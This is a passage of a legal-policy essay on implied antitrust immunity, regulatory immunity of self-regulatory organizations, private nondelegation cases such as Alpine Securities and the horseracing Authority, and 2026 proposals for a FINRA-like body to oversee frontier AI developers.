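A trial judge in New York took a similar approach in January 2010, less than two months after the short-sale decision. Auction rate securities are bonds and preferred shares whose interest or dividend rates are reset at regular auctions. Brokers had often bid in them to make sure there were enough buyers. In early 2008 almost all of the brokers stopped, and on February 13, 87 percent of the auctions failed. The city of Baltimore alleged that the brokers had conspired to stop bidding. As Weinstein recounts, the judge found immunity because the SEC let brokers manage auctions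 jointly and might let them bid jointly to revive the market.

The SEC was at least responding to the collapse. Its settlements, including one of nearly $30 billion with Citigroup and UBS, made brokers buy the securities back from their clients at full value. This helped investors, but it did less for the cities and companies that had issued the securities and had also suffered from the failed auctions.

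### Buyouts: disclosure is not enough

Private equity firms often buy companies with borrowed money, which is called a leveraged buyout. For large purchases, several firms may bid together in a "club deal". Shareholders of companies bought this way alleged that between 2003 and 2008, leading firms had divided up the market for buyouts of more than $2.5 billion. The firms allegedly submitted sham bids, agreed not to bid, and gave losing bidders a share in the final deal. The suit could have covered up to 36 transactions.

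In *Dahl v. Bain Capital Partners, LLC* (2008), Judge Edward Harrington let the case proceed. The buyout firms claimed immunity because a company being bought has to make many filings with the SEC. Harrington replied that the SEC required disclosure but did not regulate how the firms bid. The firms' own chart, shown to him at a hearing, supported this point. It listed the SEC as regulating underwriters' practices in *Billing* but only as requiring disclosures in buyouts. Because the SEC had no authority over the bidding, it could not have exercised any, and an antitrust judgment could not conflict with its regulation, so none of the four factors was met.

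Hundreds of millions of dollars can depend on whether immunity applies. According to *Dahl v. Bain Cap. Partners, LLC*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers at Robbins Geller, the defendants eventually settled for $590.5 million, and another judge approved the settlement in March 2015.

The distinction between disclosure and control is sound, but Harrington went too far in writing that the securities laws did not reach these buyouts because they were private. The companies being bought had publicly traded shares, and a court that described the activity as broadly as Jacobs did a year later might have called it the takeover of public companies and found it well within the area the SEC regulates. In *Finnegan v. Campeau* (1990), the Second Circuit had found collusion between bidders immune under the statute that governs tender offers. A judge in Washington State, facing similar allegations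 in 2008, thought *Billing* had narrowed the doctrine since *Finnegan* and refused immunity because the SEC had no authority to prevent bid rigging.

Courts have also looked at what an agency does when it learns of collusion. In 2010 a New York judge considered alleged bid rigging in derivatives that local governments buy when they issue bonds. The Internal Revenue Service regulated the bonds, but Weinstein reports that it had not regularly policed the bidding and had passed some allegations to the Antitrust Division. Those referrals make it hard to argue that antitrust suits would disrupt the agency's work.

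### Futures: approval of a particular rule

The clearest extension of *Billing* beyond the SEC involves the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures exchanges. In 2003 a new company, U.S. Futures Exchange, planned an electronic market to compete with the Chicago Board of Trade's trading floor. It needed a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either defaults. It negotiated with the clearinghouse the Board of Trade already used, where traders' existing contracts would have given the new market some initial business.

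According to Judge Daniel Manion's 2020 opinion in *U.S. Futures Exchange v. Board of Trade of the City of Chicago*, the Board of Trade heard of the plan and then proposed a rule to move all its open contracts to the clearinghouse of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The CFTC approved the rule after more than a month of deliberation. The new exchange opened in February 2004 without those contracts and failed.

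The Seventh Circuit held that the rule was immune. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Nixes Sherman Act Claims Based on the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* explains that the CFTC had clear authority over exchange rules and had used it to approve this one, despite arguments that the rule would harm competition. The court also called implied immunity an antitrust doctrine and rejected the idea that it belongs only to securities law.

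The basis for immunity here is much stronger than in *Electronic Trading Group*. The exchange submitted a written rule, opponents could object, and the CFTC approved it. A later antitrust judgment would have directly contradicted that decision. The case is still uncomfortable because an established exchange used its rulebook to deprive a newcomer of liquidity, but the CFTC knew of that objection when it approved the rule.

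The company also complained that the two established exchanges had delayed its license by filing 54 objections with the CFTC, most of which the agency rejected. Manion dismissed this claim under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects businesses that petition the government, even if their aim is to hurt a competitor. The protection comes from the constitutional right to petition and doesn't depend on a regulatory scheme. It has exceptions for baseless petitions and, in proceedings that resemble a trial, for deliberate falsehoods. Manion found the objections reasonable. He also found that the CFTC's review resembled rulemaking more than a trial, because both sides could lobby officials privately and the objectors did not testify under oath.

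### Swaps and the Dodd-Frank savings clause

Congress can prevent implied immunity by writing a savings clause that mentions antitrust law, as *Trinko* showed for telephone companies. It did so again in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which brought most swaps under CFTC and SEC supervision. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments. In a credit default swap, for example, one party pays regular fees and the other pays out if a borrower defaults.

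Investors in credit default swaps sued a group of banks under the Sherman Act, and the banks argued that Dodd-Frank's rules for swaps had displaced antitrust law. In *Value Recovery Fund LLC v. JPMorgan Chase & Co. et al* (2014), Judge Denise Cote dismissed the monopolization claims and the claims for damages on investments made before the fall of 2008, but let the rest proceed. Weinstein reports that she relied on the savings clause to reject the immunity defense. In 2017, another New York judge adopted her analysis in a case about interest rate swaps.

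The clause made the four factors largely irrelevant, so the banks could not win by showing that regulators supervised swaps closely or that juries might misunderstand the market. A bank may therefore be liable for fixing swap prices even if it is immune for fixing the fee for lending a share. Weinstein doubts that lawful cooperation is any easier to separate from unlawful cooperation in swaps than in shares. He thinks the different treatment has more to do with when Congress passed each statute, and the politics at the time, than with the merits of antitrust enforcement in each market.

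That follows from the doctrine, though it looks arbitrary as policy. Courts imply immunity because they think Congress would have wanted it, so they have no reason to guess when Congress has said otherwise. The clause doesn't create liability, so the investors still had to prove an antitrust violation.

### How far the doctrine has traveled

Weinstein found 26 decisions from 2007 to early 2019 in which defendants claimed immunity under *Billing*. They succeeded in five. Two of the five were the trial and appeal rulings in the short-sale case, so defendants won immunity in only four disputes, which concerned short sales, auction rate securities, the Chicago futures exchange and a Medicaid plan in California.

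The common claim that courts have rarely extended *Billing* beyond securities markets is therefore accurate. Judges refused immunity in cases about gas pipelines, flights across the Pacific and betting on horse races. But two of the four disputes in which defendants won immunity arose outside securities law, and a federal appeals court has since endorsed one of those decisions. Courts do not confine the doctrine to the SEC, though they mostly find that other regulatory schemes don't meet its conditions.

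As Weinstein points out, the figures also cannot show how many people decided not to sue because they expected to lose on immunity. This deterrent effect is probably largest in securities, where defendants have done best.

Most other industries lack the combination found in *Billing*: competitors who have to cooperate, an agency that decides in detail how they may do so, and a fine line between what it allows and what it forbids. In the pipeline case, the judge thought that federal energy regulation posed less risk of conflict with antitrust law than the SEC's rules did. In the airline case, the judge observed that courts rarely applied the doctrine outside securities, which is true but a somewhat circular reason for refusing to apply it.

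The Medicaid case, the exception outside finance, concerned a provision of the Social Security Act about a single managed-care plan with a monopoly in one county. An antitrust court could hardly condemn the monopoly without contradicting that provision, so the judge did not need to rely on *Billing*'s theory about mistaken juries.

Defendants without immunity can still argue, under *Trinko*, that regulation makes an antitrust claim unnecessary. Courts have read that decision narrowly too. In a 2017 case about access to a jointly owned pipeline system, the Tenth Circuit held that *Trinko* protects a single company's refusal to deal but not a joint refusal. This makes *Trinko* of little use to an SRO whose members act together. The same year, a judge in Washington, D.C., blocked a merger of the health insurers Aetna and Humana after finding that the Medicare agency had little ability to stop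 the merged company from raising prices.

### When an exchange acts as a regulator

Courts also bar private plaintiffs from suing SROs for damages over their regulatory acts, a protection that is easy to confuse with implied antitrust immunity. Courts bar these suits because an exchange that disciplines a broker is doing work the SEC would otherwise have to do, and the SEC could not be sued for it.

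Implied antitrust immunity can protect any company in a regulated market, such as the banks in *Billing*, but only from antitrust suits. Regulatory immunity covers private damages suits in general, but it protects only the SRO and its officers. To decide whether regulatory immunity applies, a court asks what function the SRO was performing, not whether two statutes conflict.

The Second Circuit's *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets, Inc.* (2017) lists six settings in which that court had granted SROs absolute immunity. They include disciplining members, enforcing and interpreting securities rules, referring members to the government for prosecution, and announcing canceled trades. The immunity applies even when an SRO does its job badly or dishonestly. In an earlier case, investors alleged that the New York Stock Exchange had knowingly let trading firms submit doctored reports and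 had warned the firms of coming investigations. The Second Circuit held the Exchange immune because the allegations concerned its supervision of members.

Harold Silver would probably face this obstacle today. An exchange that ordered its members to cut off his wires could argue that it was overseeing them, and a damages suit might fail before the judge considered the antitrust claim. He would then have to rely on the SEC's power to review the exchange's decision.

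But exchanges are also businesses, and most now operate for profit. In *City of Providence*, investors sued several exchanges for securities fraud over products sold to high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within fractions of a second. The products were detailed data feeds, space for traders' computers close to the exchange's own, and special order types. The investors said these products gave the fast traders an unfair advantage and that the exchanges had concealed its full extent.

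The trial judge had found the exchanges immune from claims over their data feeds and order types. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that an exchange that sells services to traders is running its own market and acts as a regulated company. The exchanges had legal duties concerning market data, and the SEC had approved some of the products, but neither fact made selling those products a regulatory function. The court refused to rehear the case the following March (Mealey's, 2018).

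The Eleventh Circuit had already drawn a similar line in *Weissman v. Nasdaq*, in which an investor alleged that Nasdaq had promoted shares of the telephone company WorldCom to increase trading and its own income. Foley & Lardner (2018) saw courts as increasingly unwilling to treat exchanges' commercial activities as regulatory. Suits over how exchanges police their markets have not become easier in the same way. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of traders' claims that the options exchange Cboe had failed to stop manipulation of contracts tied to its volatility index. Reed Smith (2022) concluded that the ruling made it harder to sue futures exchanges and other SROs that the CFTC oversees.

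An exchange that loses regulatory immunity may still have implied immunity. If competitors challenged its data fees under antitrust law, it could not claim to be acting as a regulator when it sold the data. But it could argue that the SEC reviews such fees and requires them to be fair and reasonable, and that an antitrust court might disagree with the SEC. The judges in *City of Providence* left open whether the SEC's approval of an exchange's rules could itself bar a suit over conduct that followed them.

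## The FINRA, horseracing and dental board cases: how much supervision the law requires

An agency's supervision can protect an SRO from antitrust suits. If a statute gives the SRO power to bind and punish people, the Constitution also requires supervision, because private bodies may not exercise government power on their own. The constitutional rule keeps that power under accountable officials, whether or not competition is affected. In antitrust cases, courts ask whether a government has really taken responsibility for a restraint that competitors would otherwise have no right to impose. An SRO can therefore meet one requirement and fail the other.

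A voluntary association that only enforces its members' promises avoids the constitutional problem, but it also has no regulatory statute to rely on in an antitrust suit.

### Two coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may exercise government power only if an agency controls it, draws heavily on two coal cases. In 1935 Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal and representatives of more than half the miners agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), objecting that Congress had given power to private persons whose interests were often "adverse to the interests of others in the same business".

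Congress tried a different arrangement for coal prices, in which local boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). As the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) explains, the Court emphasized that the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and that the commission determined the prices. Producers no longer had the final decision, though they still had a stake in it.

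The boards in *Sunshine Anthracite* only made proposals, so the case gave little guidance on a private body that investigates and punishes people, which is much of what FINRA does.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024)

FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, in 2022 and ordered it to stop certain practices. It later accused Alpine of violating that order and began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm immediately. Alpine asked a federal court to stop the proceeding, but the trial judge refused because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024).

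On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit reversed in part by two votes to one. FINRA could continue its proceeding, but it could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits of the decision or, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024), the time to seek review had run out. A brokerage firm can do little business without FINRA membership, so an expelled firm has to shut down its securities trading. Even if the SEC later ruled for Alpine, the firm might no longer exist. The court distinguished expulsion from other sanctions for this reason, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

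*Alpine* is a narrow decision. The court held only that Alpine was likely to succeed, which is the standard for a preliminary injunction, and its ruling did not affect FINRA's other penalties. Judge Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding. But the majority's reasoning could also apply to a bar, which excludes an individual from the brokerage industry. FINRA Rule 9370, not the Exchange Act, suspends penalties during an appeal to the SEC, and it does not suspend bars or expulsions, so a barred broker may lose his livelihood before the SEC has reviewed his case.

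### Who has the last word on horseshoes?

The most extensive litigation over private regulators concerns thoroughbred racing. In the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, Congress authorized a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Owners, trainers, jockeys and others in the sport must register with it and obey its rules. The FTC oversees the Authority, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

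Congress modeled the statute on the Exchange Act but at first gave the FTC less power over the Authority's rules than the SEC has over an exchange's. The FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not second-guess the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in November 2022 that this arrangement put the private body above the agency.

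Congress quickly amended the Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in language nearly identical to the provision that gives the SEC power over FINRA's rules. The Authority still drafts the rules, and the FTC must approve those that are consistent with the Act, but the FTC can now rewrite any rule it disagrees with. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since upheld the Authority's role in rulemaking.

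The racing groups objected that a bad rule could stay in force while the FTC worked on a replacement. In the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan replied that the FTC could delay the rule's effective date, and that if it didn't, someone subject to the rule could challenge it then.

### A private police force for racing

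The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and suspensions, and sue for injunctions in federal court. It hires another private organization to enforce the doping rules. Anyone punished can ask an FTC administrative law judge to decide the case afresh, then ask the commissioners to review the result. The penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

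The Fifth Circuit held these enforcement powers unconstitutional in 2024 and again in June 2026. Judge Duncan reasoned that the FTC's review comes too late, because by the time it can review a fine, private investigators may have questioned a trainer, searched her barn and decided her guilt. If she settles, the FTC may never review the case. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. Even if the police could later cancel the tickets, most people would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

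One of his examples was a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer two weeks after the ban began. They fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, although they accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban and had forgotten about it. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

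The Authority's lawsuits are an even clearer problem, because it can ask a court for an injunction and the Act gives the FTC no role before or after it sues.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's enforcement powers in 2023, and a divided panel of the Eighth Circuit agreed the next year. The Sixth Circuit relied on the FTC's power over the Authority's rules, including those about enforcement. The FTC could use that power to forbid overbroad subpoenas, for example, or to give suspects a full hearing and a free lawyer. The court reasoned that the FTC could control every part of enforcement this way. Duncan answered that an agency may regulate how the Authority searches a barn, but cannot take over a power that Congress assigned to the Authority.

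These judges all apply the test from *Sunshine Anthracite*, but they disagree about when the agency must be in control. The Sixth Circuit considers it enough that the FTC can set limits beforehand and undo a penalty afterward. The Fifth Circuit requires the agency to control the decision to investigate or punish someone at the time the private body makes it.

### The Supreme Court sends the cases back

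On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court set aside all three appeals courts' judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided three days earlier. That case concerned the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) use of a private company to help run a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The company estimated how much the fund would need, and the FCC used the estimates to set the contributions that telecommunications firms had to pay. The Court upheld the arrangement, finding the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which appointed its board, approved its budget and could review its actions afresh.

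The Sixth and Fifth Circuits both kept their earlier positions. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit again upheld the whole statute. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". The Fifth Circuit distinguished the telephone company's work as "just doing arithmetic", which had no legal effect until the FCC approved it. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July 2026.

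The racing groups brought a facial challenge, which attacks the enforcement provisions as a whole rather than their use in a particular case. To win, they must show that the provisions could never operate constitutionally. The Justice Department therefore needs only one valid example, and it gives the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and penalizes him, and an FTC judge then watches the same video and decides for herself. The Department argues that the Authority has, in practice, only made a recommendation.

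That is true only if someone suspends the penalty during the review. Otherwise the jockey may serve it before any government official has seen the video. Still, the FTC can suspend penalties, so the example may be enough to save that part of the statute. Particular punishments would remain open to challenge. The example does not help the Authority's lawsuits, which the FTC does not review.

By late August 2026, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana had asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the government and the Authority had asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. The Justice Department urged the Court to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold the states' petition until it had decided that case. Even if the justices agreed promptly, they would be unlikely to rule before 2027, so in December 2026 the answer still depends on the region. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the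 Races* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling, which limits the practical effect of the disagreement. The Authority's rules remain in force in Texas and Mississippi, but separate litigation has blocked them in Louisiana.

### What the racing cases mean for FINRA

The Authority defended itself by pointing to FINRA, which courts have repeatedly upheld. The Fifth Circuit found the comparison unhelpful because the older FINRA cases had mostly concerned rulemaking, and none had considered a claim that Congress had delegated executive power to a private body. The court also found that the SEC has much more control over FINRA's enforcement than the FTC has over the Authority's. The SEC can itself investigate brokers, issue subpoenas, sue violators, revoke FINRA's registration and remove FINRA's directors. Unlike the Authority, FINRA cannot sue violators in federal court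 for injunctions.

The Fifth Circuit expressly declined to decide whether FINRA is constitutional. Some of its reasoning would also apply to FINRA, which opens investigations and imposes fines without asking the SEC first. If the Supreme Court adopted the Fifth Circuit's view, FINRA's defense would rest largely on the SEC's power to step in.

### Could Congress create a FINRA for AI?

In 2026 several proposals for regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, used FINRA as their example. Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA is itself unconstitutional. The foundation had recently made the same argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

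Morgan's objection rests on the Appointments Clause, which requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent but lets Congress allow the President, the courts or the heads of departments to appoint lesser ones. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but nobody appointed them in any of these ways. Morgan concludes that an AI regulator on the same model would also be illegal. On this theory, better supervision by an agency would not help, because people who were not properly appointed would still be exercising the power.

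The obvious reply to an Appointments Clause challenge is that the clause applies only to the government. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, for governmental purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The Fifth Circuit used this test to reject a challenge to the horseracing Authority, which private parties had incorporated in Delaware and whose board chooses its own members. FINRA seems to fall outside the clause for similar reasons. The trial judge in *Alpine* held that the clause did not apply to FINRA, and the D.C. Circuit did not reach the question.

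Morgan's article does not address *Lebron*. His position has some support in a 2007 opinion in which the Justice Department reasoned that anyone with significant and continuing government authority is an officer, even in a private job. But even the Fifth Circuit, the court most hostile to private enforcement, rejected Morgan's theory, and it thought that only the Supreme Court could adopt the Justice Department's approach in place of *Lebron*. It added that the private nondelegation doctrine would stop Congress from avoiding the clause by handing executive power to a corporation.

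The two doctrines make it hard to decide who should appoint the board. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's power to appoint the company's board helped show that the company was subordinate. But if Congress charters an AI regulator and has an agency appoint most of its directors, *Lebron* may make it part of the government. That can work if officials make the appointments properly, though the regulator would no longer be an SRO in the usual sense. The SEC appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, and the Supreme Court approved that method in 2010, though it struck down the limits on removing members.

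If the industry chooses the board instead, it raises the due process concern from *Carter Coal* that interested people would be regulating their competitors. Racing groups made this argument against the horseracing Authority and lost, partly because five of its nine directors must come from outside the industry and none may have a financial interest in the horses it regulates. An AI regulator with directors from the major developers could not use the same defense.

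Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more sympathetic to the idea. In the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he calls the case for delegating authority to private experts serious but incomplete. The government has less expertise than AI developers and makes rules too slowly for the technology. But audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly, and he thinks its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

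An agency that delegates because it lacks the expertise to write a rule for testing AI models may also struggle to tell whether a private body has written a good one. In the constitutional cases, courts mainly ask whether the agency has the power to decide, so an agency that barely understands the rules it approves might still pass. The antitrust test for state bodies is stricter on this point.

### The dentists of North Carolina

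North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members had to be practicing dentists. Dentists complained after other businesses began whitening teeth at lower prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering these businesses to stop and warning them that they might be committing a crime, according to Midpage's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. The businesses left the market, and the FTC brought a case against the board.

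The dental board claimed state-action immunity, which comes from the Supreme Court's holding in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that the Sherman Act does not apply to a state acting as a sovereign. A state may therefore adopt a policy that restrains trade. Private parties who carry out such a policy share the immunity only if the state has clearly expressed the policy and actively supervises them. The board argued that it did not need supervision because it was part of the state.

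In *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion held that a board needs active supervision to have antitrust immunity if a controlling number of its decision-makers work in the occupation it regulates, because they may confuse their own interests with the public's, even in good faith. The board had no immunity because it did not claim that anyone had supervised its letters.

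Kennedy wrote that the state need not manage a board's daily work, but its review must provide "realistic assurance" that the board is promoting state policy rather than its members' interests. He listed four requirements:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision as well as the procedure behind it.
- The supervisor must have power to veto or modify particular decisions.
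- The state must actually make a decision, since the mere potential for supervision is not enough.
- The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

FTC staff later published guidance for state boards, which the California Board of Occupational Therapy distributed to its members in *Agenda Item 20* (2016). The guidance recommends that the supervisor gather the relevant facts, evaluate the merits and explain its decision in writing. Supervision must also come before the restraint takes effect.

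Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the board's status as a state agency should have ended the case. But if the label "state agency" were enough, a state could let any trade exclude its competitors by making its members officials. Alito also asked how many dentists amount to a controlling number, and whether a dentist who does not whiten teeth participates in the whitening market. The majority left these fair questions largely unanswered.

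### Why the dental test does not govern federal SROs

State-action immunity is based on respect for the states as separate governments. A federal court must decide whether a restraint is the state's own policy or the state has only let private firms ignore federal law. FINRA cannot claim this immunity, because the SEC, which supervises it, is a federal agency. For FINRA, a court asks what Congress intended when one federal statute conflicts with another, and applies the four factors from *Billing*.

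Federal SROs can therefore obtain immunity with much less supervision. In the 1975 *NASD* case, the Court treated the SEC's decades of silence about restrictions on mutual fund shares as an informed judgment in their favor. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), by contrast, title insurers had jointly filed rates that took effect unless the state objected, and officials in some states had barely checked them. The Court held that the insurers lacked active supervision. The short-sale decision, which protected fees the SEC had never regulated, would also have been hard to justify under the state test.

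A self-regulatory body that a state created for an industry would have to meet the stricter standard, and a state agency controlled by active members of the industry would too.

### Powers that would satisfy both bodies of law

A federal SRO has the best chance of surviving both constitutional and antitrust challenges if its agency approves every binding rule before it takes effect and can rewrite the rule for policy reasons. The 2022 horseracing decision shows that the power to review rules only for consistency is too weak. For antitrust purposes, the agency should also consider the effect on competition and explain its decision in writing, as the CFTC did less formally when it weighed objections to the Chicago Board of Trade's clearing rule. Automatic approval after a missed deadline, which the Exchange Act allows, probably does little constitutional harm if the agency can change the rule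 later, but it is poor evidence that anyone supervised the rule's effect on competitors.

The agency should also be able to review penalties before they take effect. *Alpine* requires this for expulsion, at least in the D.C. Circuit, and the Fifth Circuit's reasoning favors it for lesser penalties too. Delaying penalties would have protected Harold Silver, who lost his wire connections without first getting a hearing, but it can also leave a dangerous firm in business for months. In such emergencies the agency, rather than the self-regulatory organization, could order a temporary suspension, with a prompt hearing afterward.

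Finally, the agency needs its own power to investigate, issue subpoenas and bring cases, and to remove the SRO's directors or revoke its authority if the SRO fails. An agency that can only review penalties cannot correct an SRO that protects its leading members by never charging them. The NASD did not investigate the missing eighths on Nasdaq, so the SEC had no penalty to review. Bringing its own cases also helps the agency show that it uses its authority, which is the second factor in *Billing*.

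Even all these powers do not guarantee antitrust immunity, because Congress can preserve antitrust claims with a savings clause. They also do not settle how much a private body may investigate on its own. Until the Supreme Court decides the horseracing cases, the safest design would have the agency approve the SRO's searches and subpoenas in advance and bring any lawsuits itself.

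## Proposals of 2026 for a federally supervised AI body

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, disable its most powerful models. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Its rival OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch its next model only to partners the government had vetted. Neither developers nor officials liked working this way, and support grew quickly for a law student's proposal, published in April, to create a body modeled on FINRA that would write safety rules for AI developers under a federal agency's supervision.

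The proposals differ on who should supervise the body and how strictly it should enforce its rules. Most do not mention antitrust law, although all would let competitors help decide when each of them may sell a new product.

### Thomas's two articles

In his April article, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued that a developer that spends more time on safety releases its models later and loses customers to those that spend less. He proposed that Congress require every developer above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join an SRO under a new agency. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that included every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI, would become the SRO. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors.

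By July Thomas had changed several parts of the plan. The first members would be companies that maintain a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold only a handful of models had reached. The supervisor would later replace this threshold with a test of what models can do. Thomas wanted to build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models, instead of creating a new agency. Members would elect the industry directors, and independent directors would outnumber them by two or three.

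The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, and both the board and the supervisor would have to approve them. The supervisor could also order the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the proposal was inadequate. Enforcement staff would audit developers at every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company that built it. The SRO would handle examinations and lighter sanctions, while the supervisor concentrated on large fines and suspending models already in use. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

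Among these proponents, only Thomas discusses antitrust law. In April he wrote that because Congress had put the SRO structure into statute, FINRA could coordinate standards among rival firms "without triggering antitrust liability", and that an AI body would do the same. In July he asked Congress for an express antitrust exception for safety coordination. He suggested that until Congress acted, the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

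### Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The FARO would set standards for building, testing and deploying the most advanced systems. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member, and the board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. The paper suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as a possible supervisor. Google would use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only as a stopgap, because it considers operation counts a poor measure of risk.

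Enforcement would be light at first. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had kept to the framework. The FARO would receive the audit reports in confidence, after the developer had a chance to fix any problems. Audits of the models themselves might become compulsory once common standards existed. Google's chapter on frontier AI says that a FARO could "address coordination problems" but does not mention antitrust.

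On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body under federal oversight without naming an agency. The body would define frontier models by their benchmark scores, and its tests could apply to open and closed models from any country. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and to be operating by the end of the year.

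He does not describe any penalties or appeals. He adds that the body could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. That would be an agreement among competitors to hold back better products, and his essay does not discuss whether it would be legal.

Other developers proposed different approaches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a government rule is not making an agreement with its rivals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June blueprint would write existing and pending state laws into federal law.

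### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. According to unnamed sources in the version that Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set the safety standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The report does not mention enforcement powers or protection from antitrust suits.

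The administration then circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The organization's members would have been the companies that produce state-of-the-art models. By August 28 the draft had stalled, and Hess (2026) wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still working out how to regulate AI at all.

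The evidence about why it stalled is circumstantial. President Trump had been reluctant before. In May he canceled an order on AI because he thought its requirements could hurt American competitiveness, and the milder one he signed in June did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)). His advisers were also divided. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on technology, feared that voluntary reviews would eventually become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)).

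These disputes predate the draft order, and Sacks later said that a self-regulatory body would be better than direct government regulation, so his opposition probably does not explain the delay by itself. The President's view may matter more. In late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported his call to leave AI "exactly where it is". Within days he was previewing a self-policing pact for the industry, and *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. The developers' own self-regulatory body is a separate project.

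### Does the SRO form bring immunity?

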